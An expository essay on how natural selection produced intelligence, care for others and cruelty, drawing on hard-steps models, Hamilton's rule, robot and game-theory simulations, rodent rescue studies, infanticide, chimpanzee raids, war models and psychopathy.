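Biologists can judge how easily intelligence evolves partly by looking for convergence, where separate lineages evolve the same trait independently. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* reports that ravens did about as well as great apes on the same tests, although the last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived more than 300 million years ago. Octopuses, whose lineage split from ours much earlier, can open jars and learn their way through mazes. They live short, mostly solitary lives without parents to teach them, so some kinds of flexible intelligence can evolve without a long childhood or learning from others.

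Image-forming eyes evolved about 40 times, but only one lineage on Earth has built radio telescopes. Some writers have argued that engineers should be able to produce human intelligence because blind evolution did. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2012 that this argument overlooks a selection effect. Whether intelligent life arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion, everyone who asks the question lives on a planet where it arose. Our own existence therefore can't tell us in any simple way which figure is closer to the truth. Philosophers dispute whether it tells us anything, since some hold that one's own existence favours theories that predict more observers.

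This problem applies less to ravens and octopuses, because people could have asked the question even if these animals had never become intelligent. Ravens and octopuses are evidence that selection can get from a simple nervous system to flexible problem-solving without extraordinary luck. Apes are weaker evidence, since they share most of their evolutionary history with us. None of these animals shows how hard it was to evolve the first cells or nerves, or to go from ape-like intelligence to ours.

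In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to infer how long intelligence usually takes to evolve from when humans appeared. The Sun will burn steadily for about ten billion years, and humans appeared roughly halfway through. Carter saw no reason for the pace of evolution to match the lifetime of a star. If intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should expect to find ourselves on a much younger planet. If it usually takes far longer than a star lasts, it will arise on only a few lucky planets, and people there will find that much of the available time has passed.

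Carter attributed the difficulty to "hard steps", events that intelligence requires but that are unlikely to happen in the time available. The chance of completing n such steps by time t is roughly proportional to t^n. Of the planets that complete them all in time, a share of (1/2)^n therefore do so in the first half, which is half of them for one step but only 1 in 32 for five. The more hard steps there are, the later intelligence tends to arrive. Carter first put the number at one or two. Scientists now expect plants, and perhaps all life on Earth, to die out in 1 to 1.9 billion years, well before the Sun burns out, so humans appeared after about 70% to 80% of the available time. This later arrival suggests more steps, and Carter raised his estimate in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007).

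Popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals and humans. Each seems to have happened only once. They are also spaced fairly evenly, as hard steps should be, at intervals averaging 0.84 billion years. The expected interval is the available time divided by one more than the number of steps, or about 0.9 billion years for five steps in 5.5 billion years.

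*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes that there may have been no hard steps. Carter assumed that only bad luck delayed evolution, but the early Earth was unfit for humans and perhaps for complex cells and animals too. On Mills and colleagues' account, conditions such as a suitable atmosphere took geological ages to develop, and each stage followed without unusual luck once the conditions it needed were in place. An event that seems to have happened once may have happened several times, with all but one of the resulting lineages dying out. Mills and colleagues do not claim that they have refuted Carter or that *Homo sapiens* in particular was inevitable.

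Both accounts fit the same dates, so timing alone can't decide between them. Mills and colleagues remove the need for hard steps, because slow changes in the planet's environment explain our late arrival as well as improbable evolutionary steps do. We therefore still don't know how hard it was for human intelligence to evolve, whereas convergence is fairly good evidence that selection can readily produce raven-like intelligence.

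### What keeps a flexible mind useful

A mind that could learn anything might still learn nothing useful, because it would have countless things to notice and countless ways to respond, with little time to choose. Burkart and colleagues describe several inherited biases that narrow the options. Human infants prefer to look at faces. Animals learn to fear snakes more readily than flowers, and to connect nausea with a taste more readily than with a sound. In each case, selection has made some things easier to learn than others while leaving much of the content to experience.

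An animal may also inherit a goal, such as a rough template of a safe burrow or good food, and learn how to find one in its own surroundings. As with hunger, the animal seeks the food or shelter, not fitness. Selection thus produced flexible learners that use intelligence to find better ways of getting what their inherited drives favour.

In humans, learning can also change people's goals. Young animals of many species copy adults, which is usually sensible because those adults have survived. People also adopt the goals of those they admire, or of the majority around them. A child born with a taste for sweetness and a wish for approval can grow up to want to perform a violin sonata perfectly, a goal that no gene specifies.

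## How did selection produce care for others?

Many of people's goals concern the welfare of others. Parents sit up with a sick child, friends lend each other money, and a few people run into burning houses to save strangers. Biologists call an act altruistic if it lowers the helper's own reproduction and raises someone else's, whatever the helper feels. Compassion is the motive of someone who is moved by another's suffering to relieve it. Altruism and compassion can occur separately. A worker ant is altruistic but probably feels no compassion, while a nurse may feel a great deal of compassion in a paid job that doesn't lower the nurse's own reproduction.

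An evolutionary account of care has to explain both helping others and feeling concern for them, and neither evolves easily. Tooby and Cosmides point out that there are far more ways to damage an organism than to improve how it works. A tiny puncture to the heart can kill, whereas treating a wound or soothing a baby requires some understanding of what the other needs.

### Hamilton's rule

Helping relatives is the easiest case to explain, because relatives carry copies of the helper's genes. In a simple population where each individual has one copy of each gene, a variant might make its carriers help a sibling. The helper then has c fewer offspring and the sibling has b more. Relatedness, r, is the chance that both siblings inherited the same parent's copy of the gene, which is one half for full siblings. Otherwise, the sibling's chance of carrying the variant is p, the variant's share of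 the population. The sibling's total chance of carrying it is therefore r + (1 − r)p.

On average, each act of help adds b − c individuals to the next generation, and b[r + (1 − r)p] − c carriers of the variant. The variant becomes more common if it gets more than its existing share of the addition:

b[r + (1 − r)p] − c > p(b − c), which simplifies to (1 − p)(rb − c) > 0.

Since p is less than 1, the condition is rb > c. This is Hamilton's rule, under which selection favours help when relatedness (r) times benefit (b) exceeds cost (c). If helping a full sibling (r = 1/2) costs one offspring and gives the sibling three, rb is 1.5, which exceeds the cost of 1, so the variant spreads. For the same help to a half-sibling (r = 1/4), rb is only 0.75, so the variant declines. For help to a cousin (r = 1/8) to be favoured at the same cost, the cousin would have to gain more than eight offspring.

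People share nearly all their DNA with strangers, but this doesn't make selection favour helping strangers at random. Random help benefits a gene variant that promotes helping and its rivals in proportion to their numbers, so the benefit can't change how common each one is, and the helper still loses some of its own chance to reproduce.

Animals can't inspect each other's genes, so selection has to work through cues of kinship. Akdeniz, Graser and van Veelen (2020), in *Homo Moralis and regular altruists*, cite evidence that male chimpanzees cooperate more with their mother's other sons than with unrelated males, but don't favour their father's other sons in this way, probably because they don't recognise them as brothers. Selection through such cues favours attachment to particular individuals, such as those an animal grew up with. People can form the same attachment to an adopted child.

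### Robots that evolved to share

In nature, it is very hard to measure how much helping reduces the helper's reproduction and increases the recipient's. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, avoided this problem by simulating small robots, eight to a group, that earned points by pushing food items to a white wall. Each robot had a neural network whose 33 connection strengths were its genes. Two of the network's three outputs drove the wheels, and the third determined whether the robot kept the points for an item or gave them to the other seven to share equally. Robots with more points passed on more genes, which the researchers mixed and mutated to make the next generation.

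Waibel and colleagues varied relatedness by filling the groups with different numbers of clones, and varied c and b by changing what an item was worth when kept or shared. They tried 25 combinations, each in 20 separate populations, for 500 generations. The robots started with random genes and at first shared about half their items. Sharing then rose wherever r was greater than c/b (Hamilton's rule rearranged) and fell wherever r was smaller. Where the two were equal, the average stayed near a half but individual populations drifted far apart, as expected if neither behaviour had an advantage.

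The result is more impressive because the robots broke two assumptions that theorists often make when using the rule, that mutations have small effects and that genes act independently. In tests on the evolved robots, over 40% of mutations changed foraging performance by more than a quarter, and in almost 60% of cases a mutation's effect depended on another gene. One usual assumption did hold, because a shared item was worth the same however many other robots shared. In nature, two animals that help each other may achieve more than twice what one can, and then the rule has no fixed benefit b.

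The robots' scores counted only the points they kept or received, but sharing still evolved because the shared points often went to clones. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) instead gave learning programs a reward that included each partner's payoff, weighted by genetic similarity. These programs also cooperated where Hamilton's rule predicts, but the researchers had built the rule into the reward.

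### Help that comes back

Unrelated animals can also gain from helping each other if the help is returned. George Williams outlined this argument in 1966 and Robert Trivers developed it in 1971. Suppose again that the helper loses c = 1 and the other gains b = 3. Two individuals who help each other then gain 2 each per round. A cheat who takes help and gives none gains 3 once, then nothing if the partner stops helping. If the chance of another round after each one is w, the expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − w), so a reciprocator gains (b − c)/(1 − w) in total, while the cheat gains b. Reciprocating does better than cheating when w is greater than c/b, here a third, which is the same condition as for helping relatives but with the chance of meeting again in place of relatedness.

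Reciprocators have to notice who has cheated. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* describes pairs of simulated robots that could not remember the past. Helping evolved when the partners were clones, but in all ten runs with unrelated partners, the robots ended up helping less than they would have by accident.

Reciprocity is also hard to start. The first reciprocator in a population of cheats helps everyone once and gets nothing back. Tooby and Cosmides suggest a way round this, since animals often benefit others without losing anything themselves. Someone who knows the way back to camp loses nothing by letting a lost companion follow. If the companion rewards this, the guide has a reason to do it again, and a habit of rewarding useful behaviour can spread even while it is rare. The guide must be able to understand how its actions help others,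 which may be why elaborate exchange is uncommon among animals. Care for relatives could have produced this ability before reciprocity began.

Foragers' survival could depend on exchange. Hunters have unlucky days, and illness or injury can stop anyone finding food for weeks. In *The ecological rationality of helping others* (2019), Sznycer, Delton and colleagues cite research among the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. That research concluded that 60% of the people studied would have died without a system of sharing food and care.

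Generosity can benefit the giver even when the recipient never returns it, as long as other people find out. If individuals can choose their partners, those with a reputation for generosity attract better ones. Selection can therefore favour concern for one's reputation, and being dropped by one's partners becomes a serious danger. A forager with a broken leg needs help most when she is least likely to return it, so partners who considered only what they would get back would desert her. Tooby and Cosmides call this the Banker's Paradox, because banks are similarly said to prefer lending to people who don't need the money.

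They propose that people solve this problem by becoming hard to replace. If only one person in the camp can set bones or settle quarrels, the others have a reason to keep her alive. They think this helps explain why people want others to value them as individuals, and why they distinguish true friends from fair-weather ones. They knew of no experiments on these traits when they wrote, so the explanation rests mostly on how well it fits ordinary social life.

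### Can competition between groups favour kindness?

Darwin suggested in 1871 that tribes whose members were ready to help one another would defeat other tribes. The difficulty is that selfish members of a helpful tribe also benefit from its victories. In a simple example with two groups of 100, everyone has a baseline of two offspring. Each helper provides enough for three extra offspring, shared equally among all 100 members of the group, but has one fewer as a result of helping.

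| | Helpers at the start | Helpers' offspring | Others' offspring | Helpers' share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 of 100 | 272 | 88 | 75.6% |
| Group B | 20 of 100 | 32 | 208 | 13.3% |
| Both together | 100 of 200 | 304 | 296 | 50.7% |

The share of helpers falls within each group but rises slightly overall, because the group with more helpers grows faster. Elliott Sober and David Sloan Wilson regard this as selection acting on groups. Critics reply that the overall gain won't last. If the groups stay separate, the share of helpers keeps falling in each group, and if people move freely between them, the groups soon become alike. Supporters answer that groups can split and re-form in ways that keep bringing helpers together.

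Critics also argue that the idea adds nothing to Hamilton's rule. On average, a helper's group here contains 68% helpers and a non-helper's group contains 32%. The difference, 0.36, is relatedness in the statistical sense used by modern versions of the rule. Multiplying it by the benefit of 3 gives 1.08, just above the cost of 1. Supporters generally accept this arithmetic but say competition between groups is still real. They are right, so the two sides disagree mainly over which description is more useful. Whether ancestral human groups met the conditions is a separate question of fact.

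For helping to spread this way, helpful groups must have room to grow. If each group in the example could keep only 100 of its young, the overall share of helpers would fall from 50% to 44%, because helpers would compete for places with the neighbours they had helped. Akdeniz and colleagues call this the cancellation effect. They also report that human groups differ genetically about as much as groups of other primates do, so genetic differences between groups can't easily explain why humans are unusually cooperative.

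Customs differ between human groups more than genes do. Newcomers often adopt local customs, which can keep groups distinct even when people marry between them. A group that shares food and punishes cheats may expand or attract imitators. Critics object that a custom spreading by imitation is not natural selection and need not make anyone kinder by nature. Defenders reply that customs change who does well within a group. Where cheats lose friends and marriages, genetic variants that make people feel shame or want to follow rules can spread by ordinary selection. Such selection favours loyalty to one's own group and its rules, which can go together with hostility to outsiders.

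### Why selection might favour real concern

None of this settles what goes on in the helper's mind. Piccinini and Schulz (2018), in *The Ways of Altruism*, describe deciding whether to help as the helper's decision problem. The best choice for inclusive fitness depends on how closely the two are related, whether the other will repay the help, who is watching, what happens to those who refuse, and more. No animal could calculate all this each time, so selection can only produce shortcuts that are usually good enough.

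Cells in a body and many insects help others automatically. Automatic help is too rigid for a mammal whose infant may be cold, hungry, lost or in danger. A parent that wants its infant to be well can use its intelligence to find out what is wrong. Piccinini and Schulz expect selection to favour an inborn desire for another's welfare where the need is easy to recognise and helping is reliably worthwhile, as with offspring, other close family, a partner in raising young and perhaps injured members of one's group.

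Helping the rest of the group is worthwhile only if the others don't exploit the helper, which varies between groups. They therefore expect animals to learn whom to care about. If kindness to a companion brings food, grooming or acceptance, the animal's desire to help that companion grows until it wants the companion to be well without calculating what it will get back. They expect selfish calculation only in simpler cases, such as a favour that the other is bound to repay.

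Selection might instead have made helping pleasant, so that people help for the pleasure. Piccinini and Schulz answer that satisfaction after an act need not be its motive. That is true, but their evolutionary argument is stronger against constant calculation than against a wish for pleasant feelings. Daniel Batson and colleagues addressed this more directly in experiments in the early 1980s, in which people watched someone who seemed to be receiving painful electric shocks. Those who were mainly upset themselves tended to leave if they easily could. Those who felt sympathy were more likely to offer to take the remaining shocks, although leaving would have spared them the sight.

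Real concern is also useful as a commitment. A friend who helps only when they expect a return will leave when you fall seriously ill, so if you can tell this in advance, you will look for someone safer, who cares about you. Tooby and Cosmides observe that people take insistence on immediate repayment as a sign that someone is not a friend. Pretending to care might bring the same benefits with less sacrifice, so the argument holds only if friends can detect the pretence often enough.

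### Can selection favour a conscience?

The economists Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, approached the question with a model in which individuals inherit preferences and then act on them. Each meets a partner, without knowing the partner's preferences, and reproduces according to the payoff π(x, y) from doing x while the partner does y. Like tends to meet like. A rare type has a probability σ of meeting its own type, where σ plays the part of relatedness. They found that selection favours individuals who maximise

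(1 − κ) π(x, y) + κ π(x, x), with κ equal to σ.

The individual gives weight 1 − κ to its own payoff and weight κ to the payoff it would get if its partner acted the same way, which resembles asking "What if everyone did that?" Suppose helping lowers the helper's own payoff by 1, whatever the partner does, and raises the partner's by 3. Each gets 2 if both help and 0 if neither does, so helping raises the second payoff by 2. The individual therefore helps if 2κ is greater than 1 − κ, that is, if κ is more than a third. Two individuals with a κ of one half treat each other as Hamilton's rule predicts for siblings.

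These preferences resist invasion because individuals who hold them already act in the way that would give a rare newcomer the most offspring. *Evolutionarily stable preferences* points out that a purely selfish wish to maximise one's own fitness is not stable under these conditions. An individual who tried only to have as many offspring as possible would end up having fewer.

Akdeniz and colleagues found a counterexample to the published theorem, though they also showed how to repair the theorem. Their more serious objection concerns tasks in which only the greater of two efforts counts. In one such game, each player receives four times the greater effort, minus the square of their own. Suppose σ is a half and chance decides who will work harder. Alger and Weibull's moral players make efforts of 2 and 1, so the smaller effort is wasted, and their payoffs average 5.5. Ordinary altruists,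 who give half weight to the partner's actual payoff, make efforts of 3 and 0 and average 7.5 among themselves. A few altruists among the moral players average 6.5, compared with the moral players' 5.5, so altruism spreads.

The model also fits humans awkwardly because it requires partners to be alike and ignorant of each other's preferences. People are exceptionally good at working out what others want, and they apply their morals to people they aren't related to. In an earlier model by Alger and Weibull, selection favours altruism if partners can see each other's preferences, most strongly when one partner's effort makes the other's more worthwhile. When one partner's effort replaces the other's, selection favours less altruism and sometimes spite. Selection favours partly unselfish preferences in both models, so that broader conclusion still holds despite the critique, but the case for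 a specifically moral preference is weak.

### From parental care to compassion

Selection usually modifies existing traits, and mammals already had parental care. A newborn mammal dies if nobody responds to its needs, so selection strongly favours parents who notice distress and want to end it. A small change in what triggers this response could extend it to a mate or companion.

The response can extend to young that are not an animal's own. Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues (2026), in *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice*, put pups on the far side of a shallow pool, which mice dislike entering. They tested ten mothers and ten unrelated virgin females that had lived with the mothers and had experience of pups. With water 20 millimetres deep, the virgins did better at rescuing pups than the mothers, although they were clumsier and often dropped them.

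UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others* describes a second experiment, which links this response to comforting adults. Mice that spent more time caring for pups also spent more time grooming stressed adults. When the researchers silenced brain cells that had been active during contact with pups, the mice groomed stressed adults less. Cells that were active when mice comforted adults were also needed for grooming pups, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Brain's Parenting Hub Redirects Care Toward Peers*. Both behaviours released dopamine in a part of the brain involved in reward. The two sets of cells overlap only partly, and a shared circuit in living mice can't show which behaviour evolved first. But parental care is much older and more widespread, so comforting more likely evolved from it than the other way round.

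Rodents also do things that look like rescue. Rats have opened a container to free a trapped cagemate and opened a door for one soaked in water. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint*, which recounts these experiments, attributes similar behaviour in mice to interest in the restraint itself.

In 2025 several laboratories reported that mice care for unconscious companions. In one study, mice first sniffed and groomed the companion (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*). If it stayed still, they bit its mouth and pulled its tongue, and they stopped when it moved again. They did this more to familiar mice than to strangers. When the researchers put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse usually took it out (Scientific American, *Mouse-to-Mouse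 Resuscitation*).

Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, found that anaesthetised mice woke sooner when a companion was present. Pinching the tongue also sped up recovery, while pinching a paw or the back did not. Their mice did not pull the tongues of dead companions, but those studied by Sun and colleagues did.

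Whether the mice mean to help is much less clear. The neurobiologist Peggy Mason told Scientific American that they are disturbed and curious, not attempting a rescue. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, notes that Sun and colleagues laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs, with their mouths exposed, but the sleeping ones on their fronts. The unusual posture might be enough to prompt grooming around the mouth. *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* (2025) adds that the sight of an anaesthetised companion distresses mice, so they may be trying to calm themselves. Selection could favour tongue-pulling in any of these cases, because it speeds the companion's recovery. Tongue-pulling is weaker evidence of compassion than the link between parenting and comforting.

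### Strangers, rivals and other species

People also send money to earthquake victims on other continents, who are not relatives and will never repay them. Sznycer and colleagues think this is partly because, when people lived in small groups, strangers who met were more likely to meet again than strangers in a modern city are. Turning away a good partner could mean losing years of exchange, while helping a bad one once usually meant losing little, so selection may have favoured a readiness to help first.

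In three experiments, Sznycer and colleagues asked people how much money they would give up for a stranger, who was in fact simulated by a computer. Participants gave more to strangers in need and to strangers who had been willing to make sacrifices for them. In some cases, need made no difference once a stranger had shown this willingness. We would expect this if people were looking for partners, but the experiments can't show that all help for strangers comes from this search.

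Compassion is also uneven in ways that fit the theory. People respond more to one identifiable victim than to thousands of anonymous ones, and their compassion for members of other groups less reliably leads them to help. But the bias toward one's own group can reverse. *The ingroup preference in prosocial behavior* (Zhu and Zhou, 2025) reports that at one point during the European refugee crisis, people were more willing to help outsiders than members of their own group.

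Care for other species is even harder to explain by benefits to the helper. An injured fox shares no recent ancestors with its rescuer and won't help in return. Its cries and wounds may set off a response that evolved for children and companions, and if such mistakes barely reduced our ancestors' reproduction, selection would have done little to remove them. People can also extend their care by reasoning. Someone who already minds suffering may learn that fish feel pain and start to mind that too, although no ancestor gained from caring about fish.

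Selection was more likely to limit concern for rivals, because a rival's loss could be the helper's gain. It did not always produce separate mechanisms for care and attack. Rigney (2024) explains in *A fine line between attack and care* that in mandarin voles that have never bred, brain cells that release oxytocin, a hormone best known for its part in bonding, influence both caring for pups and attacking them.

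## How did selection produce cruelty?

Cruelty means causing suffering willingly, and people do so for different reasons. A robber may hurt a shopkeeper for money and ignore his victim's pain. The shopkeeper's brother may hurt the robber in revenge, or to deter another robbery. A torturer may enjoy the suffering itself. The robber would be just as happy to get the money without hurting anyone, whereas the avenger and the torturer want their victims to suffer, so explaining one motive may not explain the others.

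### Killing another male's infants

Harm for gain is the easiest to explain, because selection favours whatever leaves more copies, regardless of what happens to the victim. *The history of sexual selection research provides insights* recounts the primatologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy's 1974 proposal that males who kill unrelated infants can father more young of their own. A nursing female usually doesn't conceive. Suppose a male monkey can expect to hold a group he has just taken over for two years, and a nursing mother in it won't conceive again for 18 months. If he kills her infant, she may conceive within weeks, whereas if he waits, a rival may replace him at about the time his own infant is born.

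According to *Strategies, costs and counter‐strategies to sexual coercion*, infanticide is common where Hrdy's argument predicts it, among mammals whose groups contain several females per male and whose dominant males father most of the young but soon lose their position. Male lions that take over a pride often kill the cubs of the males they drove out. *Infant Mortality Risk and Paternity Certainty Are Associated with Postnatal Maternal Behavior* lists estimates of the share of infant deaths caused by infanticide: 21% in mountain gorillas, 27% in lions and between 31% and 76% in chacma baboons.

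In 1999, Carola Borries and colleagues tested the DNA of wild langur monkeys and found that the males who attacked infants were not the fathers of their victims. This counted against early critics, who suspected that crowding had made the monkeys behave abnormally. A tendency to attack the infants of unfamiliar females would be enough to produce this pattern, even if the male doesn't understand how the attacks help him reproduce. That tendency can spread even though it leaves the population with fewer young.

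The same circumstances can also favour kindness. In *Eviction-driven infanticide and sexually selected adoption and infanticide in a neotropical parrot*, Beissinger and Berg (2024) studied small parrots in Venezuela. When a parent died, stepparents adopted the young about as often as they killed them. Males that adopted a widow's young went on to nest with her and started breeding earlier than their competitors.

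Females also kill infants, probably to keep food and space for their own young. *A Direct Observation of Infanticide by a Female Free‐Ranging Dog* cites a comparison that found this in 89 of 289 mammal species. In *Revisiting Infanticide in Non‐Human Primates*, Albert, Schiel and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have undercounted infanticide by females. Among reports that used the word "infanticide", 135 involved males and 53 involved females, but the difference disappeared when Albert and colleagues added deaths that researchers had called abuse, neglect or kidnapping. The correction is useful, but it doesn't weaken Hrdy's explanation, because a mother who lets her infant starve gains nothing comparable to the earlier chance to breed that a male gets by killing an infant.

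### Chimpanzee raids

Chimpanzees also kill adults. At Ngogo in Uganda, attacks often involve 10 to 20 chimpanzees, according to the primatologist John Mitani in Popular Science's *Chimpanzees’ brutal battle for territory leads to a baby boom*. They isolate a single neighbour and beat it, sometimes to death within 12 to 14 minutes. Because they greatly outnumber the victim, each attacker runs little risk.

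Between 1998 and 2008, the Ngogo chimpanzees killed 21 members of neighbouring groups. In 2009 they moved into land where 13 of the victims had lived, enlarging their territory by 22%. *Female fertility and infant survivorship increase following lethal intergroup aggression* (Wood, Watts and colleagues, 2025) compares the three years before the expansion with the three years after it. Births rose from 15 to 37, and an infant's risk of dying before age three fell from 41% to 8%. At the later birth and survival rates, a female who lived to 50 could expect 7.4 of her offspring to reach age three, compared with 2.2 at the earlier rates.

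The killers shared in these gains, because males of the group had fathered all its infants. Wood and colleagues found that the proportion of trees in fruit was no higher after the expansion, which counts against a good run of fruit as the cause of the baby boom. Mothers were probably better fed on the extra land, and fewer neighbours were left to kill infants.

This is the most direct evidence so far that raiding can raise fitness, but it comes from one unusually large group, and there was no similar group without new land to compare it with. There were also few infant deaths. Infants' estimated risk of death was 5.7 times as high before the expansion as after it, but the data are compatible with anything from 1.5 to 21.5 times.

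We can't infer our ancestors' behaviour directly from that of chimpanzees. Chimpanzees' rates of killing between groups resemble those of human foragers, but *A case of intercommunity lethal aggression by chimpanzees* notes that such killing may have evolved separately in the two species. Bonobos, which are just as closely related to us, often spend long periods with members of other groups. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* describes intense aggression among bonobos as occasional and rarer than in chimpanzees.

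### How much lethal violence did humans inherit?

A comparison across many species depends less on which ape one chooses. *The phylogenetic roots of human lethal violence* (Gómez, Verdú and colleagues, 2016) covers the causes of more than four million deaths in 1,024 mammal species. On average, members of the same species caused about 0.3% of deaths. Related species tended to have similar rates, so the researchers could predict a human rate from our place on the family tree. They predicted 2%, about seven times the mammal average, and this roughly matched the rate among prehistoric humans. The human rate was higher in most later periods and fell again in modern times.

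The anthropologist Agustín Fuentes accepts the 2% figure in *The Origin of Human Lethal Violence* (2016) but disputes what it means. He argues that if killing stayed near 2% for most of human evolution and rose when societies became more complex and unequal, the later rise needs a social explanation. He also objects that evidence that evolution has shaped violence doesn't show that violence is an adaptation, which would require evidence of its benefits.

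The 2% figure from Gómez and colleagues also combines infanticide, murder, war and cannibalism. Majolo, Wakes and Ruta (2026), in *Origins of violence*, separated several forms of aggression in 100 kinds of primate, including humans. They found infanticide in 65% of them, killing of adults in other groups in 22% and killing of adults within the group in 19%. Primates that killed in one of these ways were moderately more likely to kill in the others, but those that often squabbled were no more likely to kill. The 2% figure is a reasonable estimate of the share of early humans killed by other people, but it can't show that people inherited a general drive to violence or a specific one to make war.

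### Loyalty and war

A chimpanzee in a gang of 20 risks little, but a human warrior facing armed opponents may die for benefits that go mostly to others. Choi and Bowles (2007) proposed in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War* that willingness to fight for one's group could have evolved together with war.

The simulated people inherit two traits separately. They are either altruistic or not, and either tolerant of outsiders or hostile to them. There are 20 groups, each with 26 members of the same generation. An altruist gives up 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02, which the whole group shares. The altruist's share is less than 0.001, so altruists do worse than the rest of their group. When two groups meet peacefully, each tolerant member gains 0.001 from every tolerant member of the other group, and hostile members gain nothing.

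Meetings turn hostile more often when more people are hostile, but only hostile altruists fight. A hostile meeting is more likely to become a war when one group has a larger share of fighters than the other. If fighters make up 80% of one group and 60% of the other, the chance of war is 20%. War kills 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side wins, half of the losing group's survivors also die, and the winners' children take their places.

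Neither altruism toward one's own group nor hostility to outsiders can spread alone. Altruists who tolerate outsiders make sacrifices for their group but win no land, and without new land the group can't grow. Hostile people who aren't altruists lose the gains from trade but won't fight. Someone with both traits also does worse than other members of the group, and would have more offspring by giving up either trait. But groups with many hostile altruists take land from groups with few, so the benefits of victory go disproportionately to other hostile altruists.

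The simulated populations spend most of their time in one of two states. In the peaceful state about 15% of people are altruistic and about 15% are hostile, while in the warlike state both figures are about 85%. Chance events can tip a population from one state to the other in under 200 generations, or about 5,000 years.

The result depends on small groups, limited migration and deadly wars. Larger groups or more migration make the groups more alike, which leaves fewer differences between them for selection to act on. In the warlike state, war kills 3.6% of the population in each generation. Choi and Bowles considered this modest, because one estimate for ancestral foragers was more than three times as high. But if Gómez and colleagues are right that all kinds of killing caused about 2% of prehistoric deaths, real wars killed a smaller share of people than the simulated ones.

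Archaeologists and anthropologists still disagree about how violent prehistoric people were. Works in Progress' *The prehistoric psychopath* argues from newer evidence that prehistoric foragers were considerably less violent than most scholars had believed. However, skeletons can understate violence because many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone. *A massacre of early Neolithic farmers in the high Pyrenees* describes the idea of a non-violent past as disproved.

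Choi and Bowles acknowledged having no evidence that the genes in their model exist. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues write in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025) that most scholars now consider the genetic version implausible. They tested whether the model might instead describe changes in people's preferences. Among 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, generosity to fellow fans and favouritism towards them over the rivals each predicted who would pay to benefit their own side at the other's expense.

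Other results fitted the model less well. Among the Nyangatom of Ethiopia, who often fight their neighbours, people living near the border were more generous to their own group than those living farther away, but no more biased against the enemy. In the United States, the same person's bias varied with the rival group, which the original model doesn't allow. The model shows that loyalty and hostility could have evolved together, but these results suggest that learning plays a large part in whom people are hostile to.

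### Revenge

Suppose a robber's victim would lose 1 by hitting back, and would otherwise lose 0.5 at each of their next ten meetings. Retaliation that stops the robber saves the victim 5. But someone who retaliates only after weighing the losses and gains is a tempting target whenever retaliation looks likely to lose more than it saves. The economist Robert Frank argued in 1988 that anger solves this problem, because people are careful around someone who will take revenge even at a loss. Selection could therefore favour wanting the offender to suffer, much as it could favour real concern for a friend.

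Experiments with chimpanzees suggest that this motive is older than humans. Keith Jensen and colleagues (2007) let chimpanzees pull a rope that collapsed a table and put another chimpanzee's food out of its reach. They pulled it more often when the other chimpanzee had stolen the food from them than when an experimenter had moved the food to the other chimpanzee. In 2018 Natacha Mendes and colleagues found that chimpanzees and six-year-old children would make an effort, or pay, to keep watching while someone who had treated them badly was punished.

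Deterrence doesn't require much cruelty, but a wish for revenge has no precise limit. Someone seeking revenge may overestimate the offence or punish the offender's relatives, and the other side may then want revenge too. In some societies people also punish those who have been generous.

### People who lack compassion

Some people harm others without any of these provocations. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that combines a lack of empathy and remorse with manipulation and, often, impulsive behaviour. Twin studies find it substantially heritable, which raises the question of why selection hasn't removed it.

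The psychologist Linda Mealey proposed in 1995 that psychopathy persists because it gives people a reproductive advantage while it is rare. A cheat does well among trusting people, but as cheats multiply, people become warier and cheats meet one another more often. Biologists have a standard model of this kind, in which "hawks" fight for food and "doves" give way. Hawks do better than doves until their share of the population reaches the value of the food divided by the harm from losing a fight. If the harm is 50 times the value of the food, the population settles at 2% hawks. Mealey thought that a small number of people were born disposed to psychopathy, while others became antisocial mainly because of their circumstances.

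The alternative view is that psychopathy results from harmful mutations that arise as fast as selection removes them. In a population with one copy of each gene, a harmful variant settles at a frequency close to its mutation rate divided by its disadvantage. With one new mutation per 100,000 births and a disadvantage of 1%, about one person in 1,000 would carry the variant. If 1,000 genes affected the development of compassion, the average person would carry one such variant, and a few people would carry several.

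If psychopathy were a disorder of brain development, psychopaths should show other signs of disturbed development, such as more left-handedness. Lesleigh Pullman and colleagues (2021) combined 16 studies and found no overall difference in left-handedness. Daniel Krupp and colleagues (2012) reasoned that if psychopathy were an adaptation, psychopaths should spare their relatives. Among 289 violent offenders, those with more psychopathic traits were less likely to have attacked relatives. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who rob strangers or avoid their families will have fewer victims among their relatives anyway.

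Antisocial people may also have more children. Shuyang Yao and colleagues (2014) found that convicted criminals in Sweden did. Jorim Tielbeek and colleagues (2018) found that genetic variants associated with antisocial behaviour also tend to be associated with having more children and having them earlier. However, most criminals aren't psychopaths, and modern Sweden differs from a small band in which everyone knows who cheats. In the 1950s the anthropologist Jane Murphy worked among Yupik-speaking people on an island in the Bering Sea. When she asked one man what his people would once have done with a man who persistently lied, stole and cheated, he said somebody would have pushed such a man off the ice.

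These findings count against the idea that psychopathy, at least in its milder forms, is simply damage. None of them tests Mealey's central claim that the advantage of psychopathy shrinks as psychopaths become more common. Conditions might also have favoured more callous people at some times and less callous people at others, which would preserve the variation without any special strategy.

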